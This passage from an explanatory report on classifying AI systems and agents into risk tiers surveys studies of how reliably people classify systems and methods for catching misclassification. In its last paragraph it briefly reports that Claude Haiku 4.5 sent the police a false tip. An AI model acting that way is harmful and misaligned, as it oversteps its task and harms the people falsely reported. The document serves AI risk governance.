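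The dispute doesn't establish whether the Doctronic pilot was unsafe, but the board could only recommend a suspension. The AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office needs agreement from the agency that regulates the profession before it can approve a pilot. Companies may propose benchmarks for their own pilots, but regulators have to approve them. That is a good way to divide the work of setting requirements. A company could also let its subject experts pause a system for up to 30 days while a committee decides, a power the board seems to have lacked.

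The 40-person engineering firm has no risk team or auditors. For a level 2 system like its CV tool, a second manager who doesn't use the tool could check the classification. To run a level 3 or 4 system, such a firm would have to pay an outsider to check it.

### How consistently people classify systems

A tier is of little use if it depends on who assigned it. In 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tested whether different people classify AI systems the same way. Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, reports that 361 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, made 1,831 classifications. They read short descriptions of systems such as a missile defence system, a credit scorer and an iceberg detector.

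Each person used one of four frameworks. Three covered only a system's autonomy and impact, while the fourth had nine dimensions, including the type of data and the intended user. Aiken counted a rating as consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level.

| | Best two-dimension framework | Nine-dimension framework |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent ratings, all dimensions | 44% | 51% |
| Consistent ratings, autonomy and impact only | 44% | 43% |

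People found impact easier to rate than autonomy. With the best two-dimension framework, they agreed on the impact of five of the eight systems but on the autonomy of only two. On average, they matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings. This framework described autonomy levels as "action", "decision" and "perception" instead of "high", "medium" and "low". A summary table of the levels also helped. People who used one of the other frameworks without its table matched the experts on only 43% of ratings.

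The result for impact is mildly encouraging for worst-case classification, because the summary table defined high impact by what a system *could* lead to, such as death or a serious risk to civil rights. But people can agree on a wrong rating. For example, 76% rated the autonomy of a program that predicts drug interactions as medium, while the experts rated it low. Similarly, 64% thought a tool that scores the quality of face photographs posed a fundamental risk to human rights, although developers used the scores only to improve their systems. Aiken suggests that publicity about facial recognition may have influenced people's answers.

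The experiment tested only the last step of a worst-case classification. Participants graded a description that someone else had written and did not have to find out what a system's credentials permitted. Most were members of the public. Eleven government officials did slightly better, matching the experts on 58% of ratings, but the group was too small to support a conclusion.

*Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) found 85% agreement between two of its authors and a language model when they sorted 138 uses of AI into the EU AI Act's risk levels. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into three categories and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper warns that people with the same professional background may agree without being right. Its result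 also concerns the classification of legal requirements, not AI systems.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of a large company who classified AI systems under the Act with an online tool. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. In an earlier group of 11, several answered questions about a system's intended use by considering how people might misuse it, which often led to the wrong classification. A worst-case scheme would require them to consider misuse, so staff who have learned one scheme may need retraining for the other.

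None of these studies tested whether independent assessors give the same agent the same worst-case tier. A company can test its own scheme by having two people separately trace and grade 40 systems. It should correct the agreement rate for chance, because assessors will often agree by luck when most systems are in one tier. If each assessor puts 90% of systems in level 1 and the rest in level 2, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 85% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.17.

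### Errors and how to find them

Owners may understate a system's impact because a lower tier means less work. One sign is a cluster of estimates just below a boundary. If eleven systems have estimated worst-case losses of $9 million to $10 million and only one falls between $10 million and $11 million, somebody may be adjusting the figures to stay in level 2. An enforced cap at the estimated amount would be an innocent explanation. For systems without such a cap, the risk team can give a second assessor the list of tools and credentials without the owner's estimate, and investigate every difference of a level or more.

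An owner can also split a system to stay below a boundary. The bank could replace its payment agent with four agents, each with a cap of $4 million a day. Each alone would be level 2, but together they could lose $16 million in a day, which is level 3. Agents with the same owner, launch date and data source may be parts of a split system. Reviewers can check for this by searching the register for systems that share a credential or contribute to the same result, and classifying them as one.

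Records also go out of date. The register may list a model version that no longer runs or an owner who left last year. Each month, a company can automatically compare the register with its credential system and investigate any permission that appears in only one. It can also pick ten systems at random each year and trace them from the beginning. If three of the ten have changed level, the rest of the register probably needs checking too.

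When too many systems are in the top tier, review can become a formality. Reviews get shorter, reports look alike, and the team stops rejecting applications. To check whether reviews still work, the company can occasionally submit an application with a planted flaw, such as an undeclared release credential, and record how often reviewers find it. If they keep missing such flaws, the company should hire more reviewers or narrow the systems' permissions. Raising the threshold for the top tier would shorten the queue without making the systems any less dangerous.

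Past incidents can reveal errors that all of these checks missed. For each incident, the company compares the harm with the system's tier on record the day before, since people may revise a rating once they know the outcome. If the harm exceeded the tier, the classification was wrong. If harm exceeded the tier in five of the last 20 incidents, and all five involved credentials missing from the trace, the company also knows that the tracing step needs fixing.

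Most failures stop well short of the worst case, so an incident that did less harm than the system's tier allows doesn't show that the tier is too high. It may even show that the tier is too low. A system that can send the police a false tip, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, hardly belongs in level 1. To find systems in too high a tier, someone has to sample the top-tier paths and check whether evidence still supports every step.
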